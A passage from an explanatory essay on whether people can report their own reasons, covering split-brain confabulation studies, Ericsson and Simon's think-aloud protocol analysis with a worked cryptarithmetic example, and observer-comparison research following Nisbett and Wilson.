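Researchers may also have repeated the most striking exchanges and left out the dull ones. LeDoux, Michel and Lau say that the left hemisphere "routinely" came up with a story. Gazzaniga's article in Scientific American gives a similar impression, but it doesn't include a count of how often a patient said "I don't know". Accounts of the same exchange also differ slightly. In that article, the experimenters asked P.S. why his left hand was pointing to the shovel. Gazzaniga later told MPR News that they had asked about the chicken and the shovel together, which rather invites an answer connecting the two. A table of every command, question and reply would be more useful than another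 retelling.

Gazzaniga also told MPR News that they had asked the question "sort of confrontationally". A patient who is facing a researcher and has just watched his own hand point to a shovel may feel that he ought to know why, and say the first sensible thing that occurs to him. Marinsek and colleagues stress that P.S. answered quickly and with confidence, but people who are bluffing can do that too. Researchers could test this by telling some patients beforehand that their left hand might respond to something they couldn't name, and that "I don't know" was a good answer. If those patients still explained the shovel with the chicken shed, pressure would be a much less likely reason.

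Another objection is that the hemispheres may not be as isolated as the experiments require. Patients find ways to pass information from one to the other, which researchers call cross-cueing. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient, L.B., who could name any digit from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left. He took longer to name larger digits, and the delay grew in even steps. L.B. admitted that he was counting silently until a number "stood out". Tiny movements of the eyes or face might carry similar cues without an observer noticing.

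Surgeons may also leave fibres behind. Before magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) became available, nobody could check how complete a cut was. Funnell and colleagues tested one woman whose scan, five years after her operation, showed that some of her corpus callosum remained. When two words such as "head" and "stone" appeared on opposite sides, she often drew the thing they named together. A man with a complete cut never managed this with words such as "break" and "fast". He had seemed to combine words in easier cases, but he did so much more often when he could see the paper, so each hemisphere had probably added its own drawing to the same page.

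Leaks of this kind are a serious problem for attempts to prove that the hemispheres have separate minds, but they matter less for the claw experiment. If information about the snow scene had reached the left hemisphere, P.S. should have found it easier to give the right reason, yet he gave the wrong one. At most, a leak would mean that he knew more about the scene than Gazzaniga supposed.

### The right hemisphere reasons too

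Marinsek and colleagues, including Gazzaniga and Miller, argue that the left hemisphere tends to form hypotheses, while the right tends to check them and reject those that conflict with other evidence. On this view, the left hemisphere of a split-brain patient works without this check and may keep an explanation that other evidence contradicts. They give the right hemisphere a larger role than Gazzaniga did when he described it as "truthful" and "literal", which makes it sound as if it only records what it receives.

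Their most vivid evidence comes from patients who had not had split-brain surgery. Vadim Deglin and Marcel Kinsbourne gave people reasoning problems after electroconvulsive therapy, which had temporarily suppressed one hemisphere. In one problem, they told patients that every state has a flag and that Zambia is a state, then asked whether Zambia has a flag. With the right hemisphere suppressed, a patient answered that each state has a flag, so Zambia has one too. With the left suppressed, the same patient asked how he could possibly know whether this Zambia had a flag. The second reply is illogical, but in it the patient checks the conclusion against what he knows.

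Evidence from brain damage supports the same conclusion. Some people with damage to the right hemisphere deny that they are paralysed, and in one study of 64 patients with paralysis on one side, only those with right-hemisphere damage still overestimated what they could do just after failing to do it. The right hemisphere also does well at some perceptual judgements of cause and effect, such as whether one object made another move, so the left hemisphere cannot be the only one that makes inferences.

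Marinsek and colleagues acknowledge problems with the division of labour they propose. If losing contact with the right hemisphere removed all checks, split-brain patients should become deluded, but they don't. They suggest that the left hemisphere can do some checking itself, or that delusions also need a strange experience to trigger them. They consider two experiments with magnetic stimulation the strongest evidence against their proposal. Disrupting part of the right frontal lobe made healthy people rely more on their existing beliefs when they judged an argument, and disrupting the left removed this bias, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

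These findings weaken the idea that a single system in the left hemisphere makes up explanations while the right hemisphere only records what happens. P.S.'s replies still show that a person can make up reasons, whichever parts of the brain are involved.

### One mind or two

In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the basic findings on which the textbooks rely. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. As expected, the patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they could respond to things on either side with either hand, and even in words. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious person. In the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Pinto says he was so surprised that he repeated the experiments several times with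 extra controls. He estimated that the hemispheres could exchange perhaps one bit a second, about enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

Volz and colleagues, among them Gazzaniga, replied that the results had simpler explanations. The patients had lived with divided brains for years, long enough to get good at cross-cueing. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, so the hemisphere that saw an object might have moved either hand. Deeper parts of the brain, which the surgery leaves intact, could carry rough information about where something was. They also pointed out that in one experiment a patient could report where an object was, but not what it was, when the hemisphere that had not seen it controlled the response, as one would expect if only crude information got across.

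Pinto's group answered that cueing should take time, yet the patients had responded about equally fast with either hand. Volz and colleagues thought that control of both arms by one hemisphere could explain the similar speeds. That explanation doesn't work for spoken answers, but they said that the published report gave no response times for those. In a 1971 experiment, patients took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to name one of two numbers when it appeared on the left.

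De Haan and colleagues, who came from both camps, then wrote a joint review. They agreed that all the patients tested so far can detect a flash anywhere in view and say where it was. A patient who says he saw "nothing" on the left may only mean that he couldn't tell what it was. They did not agree on how the information crosses between the hemispheres, and said there was too little evidence to decide whether a split-brain patient has one mind or two.

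The interpreter theory can hold whether or not Pinto is right. If he is, and P.S. was one conscious person who had in some sense seen the snow, P.S. still gave a false reason for pointing to the shovel. He would have failed to put his own experience into words and supplied something else, which is a different kind of confabulation from that of a man who had no experience of the snow at all. In both cases, his words were a poor guide to what had moved his hand.

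### New patients in Germany

For a long time the debate relied on the same few patients. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested four new patients in Bielefeld. In three of them, surgeons had completely cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million fibres. In the fourth, B.T., the surgeon had intended to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming congested, as Fernandez reports. He left about a centimetre of fibres at the back.

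In one task, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient showed where, either with the same hand or by indicating the matching place on the other hand. In another, the patient felt a common object such as a spoon and named it.

| Patient | Cut | Touch shown on same hand | Touch shown on other hand | Objects named, right hand | Objects named, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
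| B.T. | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| N.R. | complete | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| T.J. | complete | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| L.J. | complete | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The three patients with complete cuts did well when a task stayed within one hemisphere, but mostly did no better than guessing when it required both. B.T. showed no sign of disconnection on any test. The numbers are small, partly because the experimenters stopped when patients became frustrated. In naming objects felt with the left hand, B.T. got only one more right than N.R. The touch results are much more convincing, especially T.J.'s. She located only 4 of 30 touches when she answered with the opposite hand, but every touch when she answered with the same hand.

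Brain scans were consistent with the behaviour. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found that activity in the two hemispheres was still widely coordinated in patients with some fibres left, but badly disrupted after a complete cut. Earlier patients with similar remnants had shown some disconnection when researchers tested them within months of surgery. B.T. had about six years to recover, so his brain may have adapted by sending more signals through the remaining fibres. Nobody tested him straight after the operation, so this is a guess.

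The new results favour the classical account of complete cuts. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's March 2026 symposium, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, Miller reported that some of the German patients had also done a computerised version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, and showed no sign of unified control. At the same session, De Haan defended the earlier findings and said that the patients could respond with either hand, or in words, even on trials where they were confident of their answers. The conflict may reflect a real difference between the two groups of patients or a difference in methods.

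Bekir, Santander and their colleagues tested communication between the hemispheres. They did not set out to test the interpreter by prompting actions through the right hemisphere and recording the reasons that patients gave. The one relevant observation came by chance, when T.J. was trying to copy patterns with coloured blocks. She couldn't even arrange four of them in a square with her right hand, and after some effort she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and got five out of six patterns right. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the interpreter may have produced this explanation, but they call the observation anecdotal. T.J. had made only two attempts with her right hand, and it is sensible to suspect bad eyesight after failing an easy puzzle.

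## The case for thinking aloud as evidence

When the shoppers explained their choice of stockings and P.S. explained why his hand had pointed where it did, they were answering questions about something they had already done. Ericsson and Simon thought that psychologists could learn more by recording what people say while they are still working on a task. They made the argument in 1980 and expanded it in a book, *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised 1993). They used a theory of how people come to say what they say to predict when those words would be informative, and did not assume that people are good observers of their own minds.

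### Evidence that nobody has to believe

Suppose a man has solved a puzzle and the experimenter asks whether he broke it into smaller goals. If he says yes, the experimenter learns very little, because the man could say yes without remembering anything about how he solved it. If he names a particular goal that would have helped with this puzzle and fits the moves he made, it is harder to see how he could have come up with it without remembering it. The evidence is better still if he mentions the goal unprompted, since he may guess from a question what the experimenter hopes to hear.

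Ericsson and Simon treat a person's remark as data, like a response time, an eye movement or a move in a game. A theory of the person's thinking has to explain what kind of process could have produced it. The researcher need not assume that the speaker has observed his own mind correctly. Ericsson and Simon argue that psychologists already reason this way about ordinary answers. No experimenter would let people just raise a hand when they had solved a problem, however honest they seemed. The experimenter asks for the solution, because it is hard to give one without having found it.

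Because this approach treats speech as behaviour, even behaviourists can use it. In *Protocol analysis as a tool for behavior analysis*, Austin and Delaney (1998) presented it to behaviour analysts, whose field descends from Watson's behaviourism.

Researchers who use remarks as data need a theory of how people produce them, just as a physicist who weighs things needs a theory of the balance. The reasoning can become circular, because researchers need a theory of thinking to interpret the remarks and then use the remarks to test theories of thinking. Ericsson and Simon admit that this is "something of a bootstrap operation". They tried to limit the risk by assuming only what most theories of memory at the time had in common.

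### What there is to say

On their account, long-term memory holds an enormous amount of information more or less permanently, while short-term memory holds only a few items, perhaps four. Those items are the heeded information, which is whatever the person is attending to at that moment. Someone thinking aloud puts some of this information into words. To report anything else, he must either retrieve it from long-term memory, which may fail or bring back the wrong thing, or work it out.

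Short-term memory keeps only a coarse record of thinking. Steps that take a second or two usually leave something there, but much faster ones don't. An adult who adds 3 and 4 attends to the two numbers, the plus sign and the answer. He gets the 7 directly from long-term memory, so he has nothing to report in between. If he multiplies 45 by 17, he has to keep track of intermediate numbers, such as the 3 he carries and the 315 he gets from 45 times 7, and he could say any of them aloud.

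The same theory explains that most people can't say how they remembered their mother's maiden name because it comes to mind in a single step. Someone struggling to recall a less familiar name may go through a chain of clues for several seconds or even minutes, and can report those clues. Nisbett and Wilson's acquaintance, who remembered his mother's name by first thinking of his uncle's, reported a clue of this kind, which is about as much as anyone could report on Ericsson and Simon's theory.

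Practice reduces what people can report. Ericsson and Simon compare it to compiling a computer program, which means translating it in advance into instructions the machine can run directly. The program runs about ten times faster, but its intermediate results can no longer be inspected. A beginner may therefore have more to say about a task than someone who has done it a thousand times. But experts who think aloud on demanding problems still talk about planning and weighing alternatives, as Ericsson and Simon (1998) note in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*.

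### Three levels of verbalisation

Ericsson and Simon divide verbal reports into three levels by what the speaker must do to produce them. At Level 1, the information the speaker is attending to is already in words and only has to be said aloud. For example, a person silently repeating "three hundred and fifteen" during a multiplication can say it aloud with almost no extra effort. They predict that speaking at this level will not change the steps of the person's thinking or slow it down.

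At Level 2, the information is in some other form, such as a mental picture, and the speaker has to find words for it. A person solving a sliding-tile puzzle may picture where a tile should go and say "move 7 up". Finding the words takes time, so the theory predicts that he will work more slowly and may leave some thoughts unspoken. It also predicts that he will take essentially the same steps as he would in silence.

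At Level 3, speakers have to do something further with their thoughts before reporting them. Drivers who must report every hazard they see have to keep checking whether what they see counts as one. People who must give a reason for every move in a puzzle may have to think about things they would otherwise have ignored. The theory predicts that this can change how they do the task, especially if the experimenter asks for information they would not normally attend to. Someone who was already weighing reasons for a move should be able to mention them without much disturbance.

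The levels also differ in accuracy. At Levels 1 and 2, the speaker may leave things out but has little reason to invent anything, since he is only voicing what is on his mind. At Level 3, he may produce new information to satisfy the experimenter, and the listener may not be able to tell it from the rest. Even a perfect Level 1 report shows only what the speaker was attending to, so if that was a mistaken belief about the puzzle, he will report the mistaken belief.

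Ericsson and Simon judged that the experiments available in 1980 supported their predictions about interference, and discussed about 30 more in the 1993 edition of their book.

### How to collect a protocol

Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce the instructions participants received in one series of experiments. They had to talk all the time while they worked and say whatever was on their minds, "however fragmentary, trivial, apparently irrelevant, impolitic, or indiscreet". If someone fell silent for more than a moment, the experimenter said "please talk", which prompted speech without suggesting a topic. Asking "Why did you do that?" would also end the silence, but the answer would be a Level 3 report.

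People, especially students, are used to explaining themselves, so Ericsson and Simon recommend a few practice problems before the experiment, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. They give "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see", "seven twenty" as a typical series of remarks. A listener who knows the method can follow it. Four sixes are 24, so the speaker carries the 2. Two sixes are 12, and the carried 2 makes 14, which gives 144 for 24 times 6. Then 24 times 30 is 720. The speaker doesn't explain these steps and shouldn't try to. Someone who starts speaking in tidy sentences has probably begun to explain the sum to the experimenter.

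Some settings also make thinking aloud impractical. A chess player who thought aloud during a match would give away his plans, and a doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis would frighten the patient. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot solved this problem for chess in the 1940s by showing strong players positions from unfamiliar games and asking them to choose a move while thinking aloud, with no opponent in the room. Later research found that people who choose better moves in this task also tend to do better in tournaments, so it seems to capture much of the skill players use in real games.

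Researchers still follow much the same procedure. In *Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving*, participants practised on multiplication problems for three minutes, and the experimenter told them that talking aloud did not mean doing "any extra thinking, different thinking, or filtering". In *Beyond retrofitting*, a study of a reading test, students practised on an anagram and a short passage, and could speak in Chinese or English. The researcher prompted them only when they had been silent for more than a few seconds, and interviewed them afterwards to clarify unclear remarks. The interviews are a sensible addition, but the answers are retrospective reports, and mixing them with the original remarks loses some of the benefit of recording people as they worked.

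Ericsson and Simon accept retrospective reports under some conditions. If a task lasts only a few seconds and the experimenter immediately asks what the person remembers thinking, some of the information he attended to should still be in short-term memory and can help him retrieve the rest. The experimenter should ask about the problem the person has just finished, rather than how he does such problems in general. Applied psychologists had learned long before to ask about particular events. In the 1950s John Flanagan described how interviewers asked pilots back from combat to think of one occasion when they had felt badly disoriented, and to say what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. A pilot could still misremember the flight, but he would be trying to remember it rather than offering a theory of disorientation.

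For longer tasks, thinking aloud is safer than reporting afterwards. *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations* gives the usual reasons: people forget steps and may add or alter others when they look back.

### DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

Newell and Simon's work on a puzzle called cryptarithmetic shows what researchers can do with a protocol once they have one. Each letter in this sum stands for a different digit:

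```
    D O N A L D
  + G E R A L D
  -------------
    R O B E R T
```

The solver knows that D is 5 and has to find the other nine digits. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to match nine digits to nine letters. Trying them all at five a minute would take about seven weeks without a break. Yet Simon and Newell point out in *Human Problem Solving* (the article, not their book of the same title) that many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less.

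People can do this because the columns restrict each other. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 = 10, so T = 0 and 1 carries into the next column. The sum in that column is L + L + 1, which is always odd, so R is odd. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O, which can happen only if E and the carry into the column add up to 0 or 10. They can't add up to 0, because E would then be 0 and T is already 0. They must therefore add up to 10, which means the carry is 1 and E = 9.

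The column also passes on a carry of 1, so in the left-hand column 5 + G + 1 = R. G can't be 0, so R is at least 7. R is odd and E is 9, so R = 7 and G = 1. In the third column from the right, A + A plus any carry must end in 9, so the carry is 1 and A = 4, since 9 is already used. For the second column to produce that carry, L + L + 1 must be 17, so L = 8. Only 2, 3 and 6 are left for N, B and O, and the remaining column works only if N = 6 and B = 3, which leaves O = 2. The full sum is 526485 + 197485 = 723970.

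Simon and Newell report that people find the digit for T first, then those for E and R, and finally those for N, B and O, in roughly that order. An experimenter can check this order against the digits people write down, so even a sceptic who distrusts everything they say has evidence that they work through the most restricted columns first.

Waterman and Newell print the opening of one participant's protocol, in which he repeats the rules of the puzzle to himself and then looks at the two Ds on the right. They divided the transcript into short phrases, each about a single topic, and coded each one. Some phrases show a knowledge state, which is what he knows about the puzzle at that point. Others show an operator, which is a move from one state to another. They needed only four kinds of operator to describe his main steps: working through a column, listing the values a letter could have, giving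 a letter a value, and testing whether a letter could stand for a particular digit. They then drew his progress as a chart that branches whenever he gives up on an idea and returns to an earlier state.

To find out whether they had understood his method, they wrote a program made up of rules of the form "if you know this, do that". According to one rule, a solver who has just learned which digit a letter stands for should find a column containing that letter and work through it. According to another, a solver who wants to know what a letter stands for should find a column where it appears. The program starts with D = 5 and the goal of finding the other letters. At each step it applies the first rule on its list that fits what it knows, and it keeps a record of every state. A simplified version went through these steps:

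| What he said | How the researchers coded it | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| "each D is 5" | Knows that D = 5 | Found the right-hand column and worked through it |
| "therefore, T is zero" | Knows that T = 0 and that 1 carries | Got the same result and checked that T could be 0 |
| "do I have any other T's?" "No." | Looks for another column with a T | Looked for one and found none |
| "2 L's equal an R" | Works through the second column | Chose R as the next letter and found the second column |
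| "R has to be an odd number" | Knows that R is odd | Concluded that R is odd |

If the program had concluded that T was 0 while the man was saying it was 6, the theory behind it would have been wrong about him. A step that the program takes but he doesn't mention is a less serious problem for the theory, because he may have taken it silently. In the table, for instance, the program checks that T can be 0, but he doesn't mention this check.

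A programmer could reproduce any protocol perfectly by writing a separate rule for every remark. Waterman and Newell recognise this and aim to find a much smaller set of rules that the solver uses repeatedly. They did not fully succeed. Researchers had already written two different programs for how this participant worked through columns, and neither fitted all 70 recorded examples. A few rules can reproduce the start of his solution, as the table shows, but matching the whole session was harder.

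The next remarks also show how much a coder has to decide. Having said that R must be odd, the man added that "any two numbers added together has to be an even number". This is literally false, since 2 and 3 make 5, but he obviously meant that any number added to itself is even. His reason for saying it is less clear. Waterman and Newell coded it as a second pass through the column, as though he were checking his conclusion. He might instead have been justifying his conclusion to the experimenter, in which case he had slipped into a Level 3 report.

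The protocol omits some steps that he must have taken. He says "5, 5 is zero" but never how he knew that 5 and 5 make 10. Waterman and Newell think it plausible that he had memorised this sum, as Ericsson and Simon's theory would predict. He doesn't mention the carried 1 until twelve phrases later, when he says "Of course I'm carrying a 1". The researchers placed this knowledge earlier, when he worked out T. They reasoned that he could only know about the carry if an earlier move had produced it, and only adding the two 5s could have done so. That inference seems safe enough in a sum, where arithmetic limits what could have happened, but it would be much riskier with a protocol from someone choosing a job or a flat.

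Waterman and Newell wanted a computer to do the coding as well, partly because it would apply fixed rules, whereas human coders rely on their own understanding of what people mean. Their program picked out key words and converted many of this man's remarks into states and moves, but it could not handle "I'm only two numbers short, aren't I?" A second person can also check the coding by repeating some of it. In *Beyond retrofitting*, a second coder independently sorted the remarks in four protocols into reading skills. Even with a coding scheme, the two coders agreed only 81.4% of the time.

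### The reply to Nisbett and Wilson

Ericsson and Simon accept nearly all of Nisbett and Wilson's results. They object to the conclusion that people have little access to their own thinking, because most of the experiments had not asked people to remember their thoughts. In the shock experiment, for example, the experimenter told participants that they had taken more shock than average and asked, "Why do you suppose you did?" Someone can answer that with a reasonable guess, which is often easier than searching one's memory. Nisbett and Wilson had shown that outsiders gave much the same answers as participants, so people could answer the questions without remembering the event.

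Nobody could have remembered the answers to some of the questions. A man who took a dummy pill and tolerated a strong shock never experienced the same shock without the pill. The experimenters discovered the pill's effect by comparing two groups, and nobody in either group had made that comparison. Similarly, readers of *Rabbit, Run* could not remember how the scene would have affected them without the baby's messy crib, so they had to imagine it.

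This is a good reason not to expect people to know the size of an effect, or even that there was one. But the experimenters in the shock study also asked people whether they had connected their symptoms with the pill, a thought they could have had and remembered. Most said they had not. Ericsson and Simon would have to say that these people either forgot the thought or never had it. If they never had it, they were right about their own thoughts, and the experimenters were wrong about how the pill had worked.

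Ericsson and Simon also point to the delay between the event and the question. That explanation doesn't fit Maier's experiment with the two cords so well, because he asked people immediately how they had thought of the pendulum. Ericsson and Simon suggest that the sight of the swinging cord led so directly to the solution that it was in short-term memory only for an instant. They point out a result that other writers had tended to overlook. The people who said the solution had come to them all at once did not remember the hint, but everyone who described more than one step mentioned it. This is what one would expect if a slower solution leaves more to remember, but it doesn't explain why some people credited the useless twirling weight instead.

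Ericsson and Simon explain false reports the same way Nisbett and Wilson do, by saying that people fill gaps in their memory by inference. They describe an experiment by Ragnar Rommetveit and Steinar Kvale in which a boy played on a wheel of fortune that showed one kind of pattern before a win and another before a loss. He learned to predict the result correctly, but when the experimenters asked how the patterns differed, he said he didn't know. They pressed him, and he gave a description that was wrong. His first answer was accurate, and if the experimenters had accepted it, he would not have given a false report.

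Better questions can sometimes recover what vaguer ones miss. In several experiments on memory, people learned to pair one set of items with a second, and then the second with a third. They then found it easier to pair the first set directly with the third, as if the middle items were helping. When experimenters questioned them informally at the end, they seemed unaware of any such help. In 1966, the psychologists Dean and Martin instead showed people each item as soon as they had learned the last list, and asked exactly what came to mind. Most people reported using at least one of the middle items. Fewer did after ten extra rounds of practice, which fits the idea that practice removes the steps that people could report.

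It is unclear whether this result applies to the students who memorized "ocean–moon" and then named Tide as a detergent. They might have reported the connection if the experimenters had asked what came to mind at the moment they thought of the word. But recalling a brand name is very quick, and under Ericsson and Simon's theory the word pair could also have made "Tide" easier to retrieve without the students attending to it. The main weakness of Ericsson and Simon's reply is that they could explain either result. If people report an influence correctly, the theory implies that they heeded it, and if they don't, Ericsson and Simon can argue that they never heeded it or have forgotten it.

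Ericsson and Simon concede that they could only speculate about what Nisbett and Wilson's participants had attended to, because nobody had recorded it. They say it would help to have people think aloud or freely recall the task just afterwards, since on their theory a question can recover only the kind of information that people would mention in those reports. An experimenter could ask a separate group of shoppers to think aloud while they chose their stockings. If none mentioned position, that would be independent evidence that shoppers don't attend to it. If many did mention it, but shoppers who chose in silence still denied its influence a moment later, Ericsson and Simon would struggle to explain why.

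The two sides agree about much of what people can report. Ericsson and Simon point out that the private knowledge Nisbett and Wilson grant people, such as their plans and intermediate results, is exactly what short-term memory holds. The two sides differ over whether people are also aware of their mental processes, but the gap is small because Ericsson and Simon have the researcher infer the process from the results people mention. Both sides also expect people to make up a theory when asked about a cause they never noticed.

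They disagree more about how much this matters. Nisbett and Wilson were interested in the reasons people give in everyday life, which often answer the kind of question Ericsson and Simon advise against asking. Ericsson and Simon wanted to know how people solve problems, and concluded that reports are a "thoroughly reliable" source if researchers collect and interpret them with care. That is too strong, because the method depends so much on a coder's judgement, but it could have settled at least one point about the stockings. A shopper thinking aloud might have said "this one's a bit thicker... no, same... this one's nicer", which would have shown whether she was comparing each pair with the one before. She probably wouldn't have said why the last pair seemed nicer. Ericsson and Simon note that people thinking aloud generally don't give their reasons unless the experimenter asks.

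## Do people know their own reasons better than an observer does?

People thinking aloud rarely give their reasons, so a psychologist usually has to ask for them. But even a correct answer may not come from introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who discovers that he is angry by seeing his expression in a mirror.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore argued that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have just a general description of the situation and the response. If people consistently do better than these observers, they must know something the observers don't. Researchers have since used this observer comparison on language models too.

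A tie between participants and observers is harder to interpret. Nisbett and Wilson took it to mean that both had relied on common beliefs about what causes what. But a woman who feels cold and a friend who sees her shivering will both say that she is cold, and the fact that the friend is right doesn't show that the woman can't feel it. Adair and Spinner (1981) objected in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that treating such similarity as evidence against introspection confounds the test.

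### The job applicant

In 1977 Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read the file of a woman applying for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. It included a letter of recommendation and a long account of her interview with the centre's director. The experimenters independently varied whether the file said that she was attractive, that her academic record was superb, that she had spilled coffee over the director's desk and that she had been in a serious car accident. Independently of these, they also varied whether participants expected to meet her or a different applicant.

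Each participant rated how much she liked the applicant, and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she thought the applicant would be. She then said how much the facts had raised or lowered each rating. The observers never saw the file. They answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect their liking for her.

Nisbett and Bellows measured the real effect of a fact by comparing the average ratings of participants who had read it with those of participants who hadn't. They then calculated the correlation between the real effects and the average reports. A correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

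| Judgement | Participants' reports and real effects | Participants' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' predictions were just as good, with a correlation of .98. Both groups did badly on the other three judgements. Nisbett and Bellows had expected this pattern. People learn from their culture what counts as a sign of intelligence, but they learn much less about what makes someone seem flexible. Some real influences are also hard to guess. For example, earlier research had found that people give better ratings to somebody they expect to meet.

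Each correlation compares only five pairs of numbers, one for each fact, so a single unusual fact could change it a lot. The low figures don't establish that accuracy was "literally nil", as Nisbett and Wilson put it. The similarity between participants and observers is harder to dismiss, because it was strong for all four judgements. When Nisbett and Wilson described their word-pair experiment to outsiders, the outsiders also expected influence from much the same word pairs as the students had reported, and both sets of answers correlated slightly negatively with the real effects.

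### What an average can hide

Nisbett and Bellows averaged participants' reports before comparing them with the real effects. Smith and Miller (1978) argued in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* that this kind of analysis was inappropriate because an average can't show what any one person knew.

Suppose the applicant's looks raised half the women's liking ratings by two points and did not affect the others. If every woman knows how she was affected, half will report two points and half will report none, for an average of one. If every observer guesses one point, the observers' average will be the same. Comparing the averages would then show no difference in accuracy, even though every woman was right about herself and every observer was wrong.

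This could explain the tie on intelligence, but it doesn't explain the errors about liking, sympathy and flexibility. If each woman had correctly reported what influenced her, the averages would have been about right too.

Smith and Miller compared each woman's reports with her own ratings, as MacCoun (1983) describes in *In Search of Introspection*, a master's thesis on the dispute. Women who said a fact had influenced them tended to have given above-average ratings. The correlations were small but statistically significant, and Smith and Miller called them clear evidence of access. But a woman who remembered giving the applicant a very high rating could have inferred that the good things in the file had impressed her. An observer who knew her rating could have made the same inference, but Nisbett and Bellows had not told the observers anyone's ratings.

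Averages cause a similar problem for the students who memorized "ocean–moon" and then named a detergent. At the experiment's average rates, about 20 of every 100 students who learned the word pair would say "Tide", but about 10 of those 20 would have said it anyway. If one of those 10 explains that his mother uses Tide, he may be completely right. The experimenters can't identify him, because they know roughly how many extra answers the word pair produced but not who gave them.

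Now suppose that 7 of the 20, about a third, say that the word pair probably influenced them. If all 7 are among the 10 students it did influence, then 17 of the 20 are right about themselves, because the 10 it didn't influence are also right. If all 7 are among the 10 it didn't influence, only the other 3 in that group are right. The experimenters would see the same totals in both cases.

Smith and Miller also complained that nothing could prove Nisbett and Wilson wrong. If a report is false, Nisbett and Wilson can say that people lack access to their thinking, and if it is true, they can say that the person's theory happened to fit or that the report described a product of thought rather than a process. The psychologist Peter White pointed out that one can always divide a process into smaller ones, so what counts as a product depends on where one stops dividing. The observer comparison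 answers part of this complaint, since it would count against Nisbett and Wilson if participants explained their judgements clearly better than observers did. But researchers would have to compare each participant with an observer trying to explain that same participant's judgements.

### Mixed results

Several researchers in the early 1980s asked each participant to judge many cases, so that they could calculate what had influenced that person. Nisbett and Lee Ross objected in 1980 that judging many cases also lets people notice patterns in their own answers, which an outsider could notice too. They also thought the method unrealistic, because nobody meets the same Belgian teacher in both a warm and a cold version. "Life itself has a between design", they wrote, meaning that we normally see only one version of events.

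White (1980) had people rate how much they would like a series of fictitious characters. One group said immediately after each rating how the information about the character had affected it. Another did so a week later, when they should have forgotten most of their thoughts and would have to rely on general beliefs. The people who answered immediately were more accurate about three of the five traits. However, *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (Sprangers and colleagues, 1987) reanalysed White's data and found no evidence that memory had helped. The researchers' own version of the experiment, with 51 students, didn't support White either.

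Wright and Rip (1981) got a clearer result with 140 high-school students and their parents, who each ranked 32 imaginary colleges. Everyone then described what had mattered in their own ranking and in those of the other two family members. People were more accurate about their own rankings than their relatives were. The comparison is fairly demanding because parents have had years to learn what their children care about, and everyone had just done the same task.

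Kraut and Lewis (1982) warned participants that they would have to report what influenced their judgements of other people. The participants' reports correlated .42 with the real influences. When Kraut and Lewis statistically removed what observers would have expected, the correlation fell to .15, which was still better than chance. An outsider could therefore have guessed much of what the participants got right.

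In a study by Weiss and Brown, however, women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. At the end, their opinions about what had affected their mood differed greatly from a statistical analysis of their records, and outsiders gave almost the same answers as the women. MacCoun notes that these women had to look back over two months, and that Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts poor reports after such a delay.

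In an experiment of his own, MacCoun gave observers much more information. Students rated 32 fictitious people, one for each possible combination of five traits such as intelligence and attractiveness. Each observer was paired with one student, read the same descriptions, saw the student's ratings and listened to a recording of the session. Overall, the reports were moderately accurate, with an average correlation of .35, but the students were not reliably more accurate than their observers. Students who reported immediately were not reliably more accurate than those who came back a week later, either. Each person's score depended on only five traits, so MacCoun could easily have missed a modest advantage.

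Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) describe in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* how this line of research stalled. White, who had set out to refute Nisbett and Wilson, concluded in 1987 that their original proposal could not yet be tested. Researchers could not tell how much introspection had gone into a report, or assume that more introspection would make it more accurate.

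### A hundred choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that much of the earlier work on choices measured people's thinking wrongly. Researchers had assumed that everybody weighs all the evidence in the same way, so a person who took a shortcut and described it accurately could appear to be mistaken.

Morris and colleagues asked participants to make 100 choices, each between two options. The options were imaginary homes to rent in two experiments and real films in a third, where participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had chosen. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as the size of a home, the quality of its kitchen and the amount of traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants said how much each attribute had mattered to them and whether they had used each of three common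 shortcuts. About 240 people remained in each experiment after the researchers excluded those who hadn't paid attention or understood the questions.

To work out how somebody had actually chosen, the researchers began with the standard rule for combining attributes. A person who follows it gives each attribute a weight *w*, represents how an option scores on it as a number *x* between 0 and 1, and adds up the results:

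*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

People don't always choose the option with the higher value *V*, especially when the two are close. The probability of choosing option A over option B is

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*V*_A − *V*_B)))

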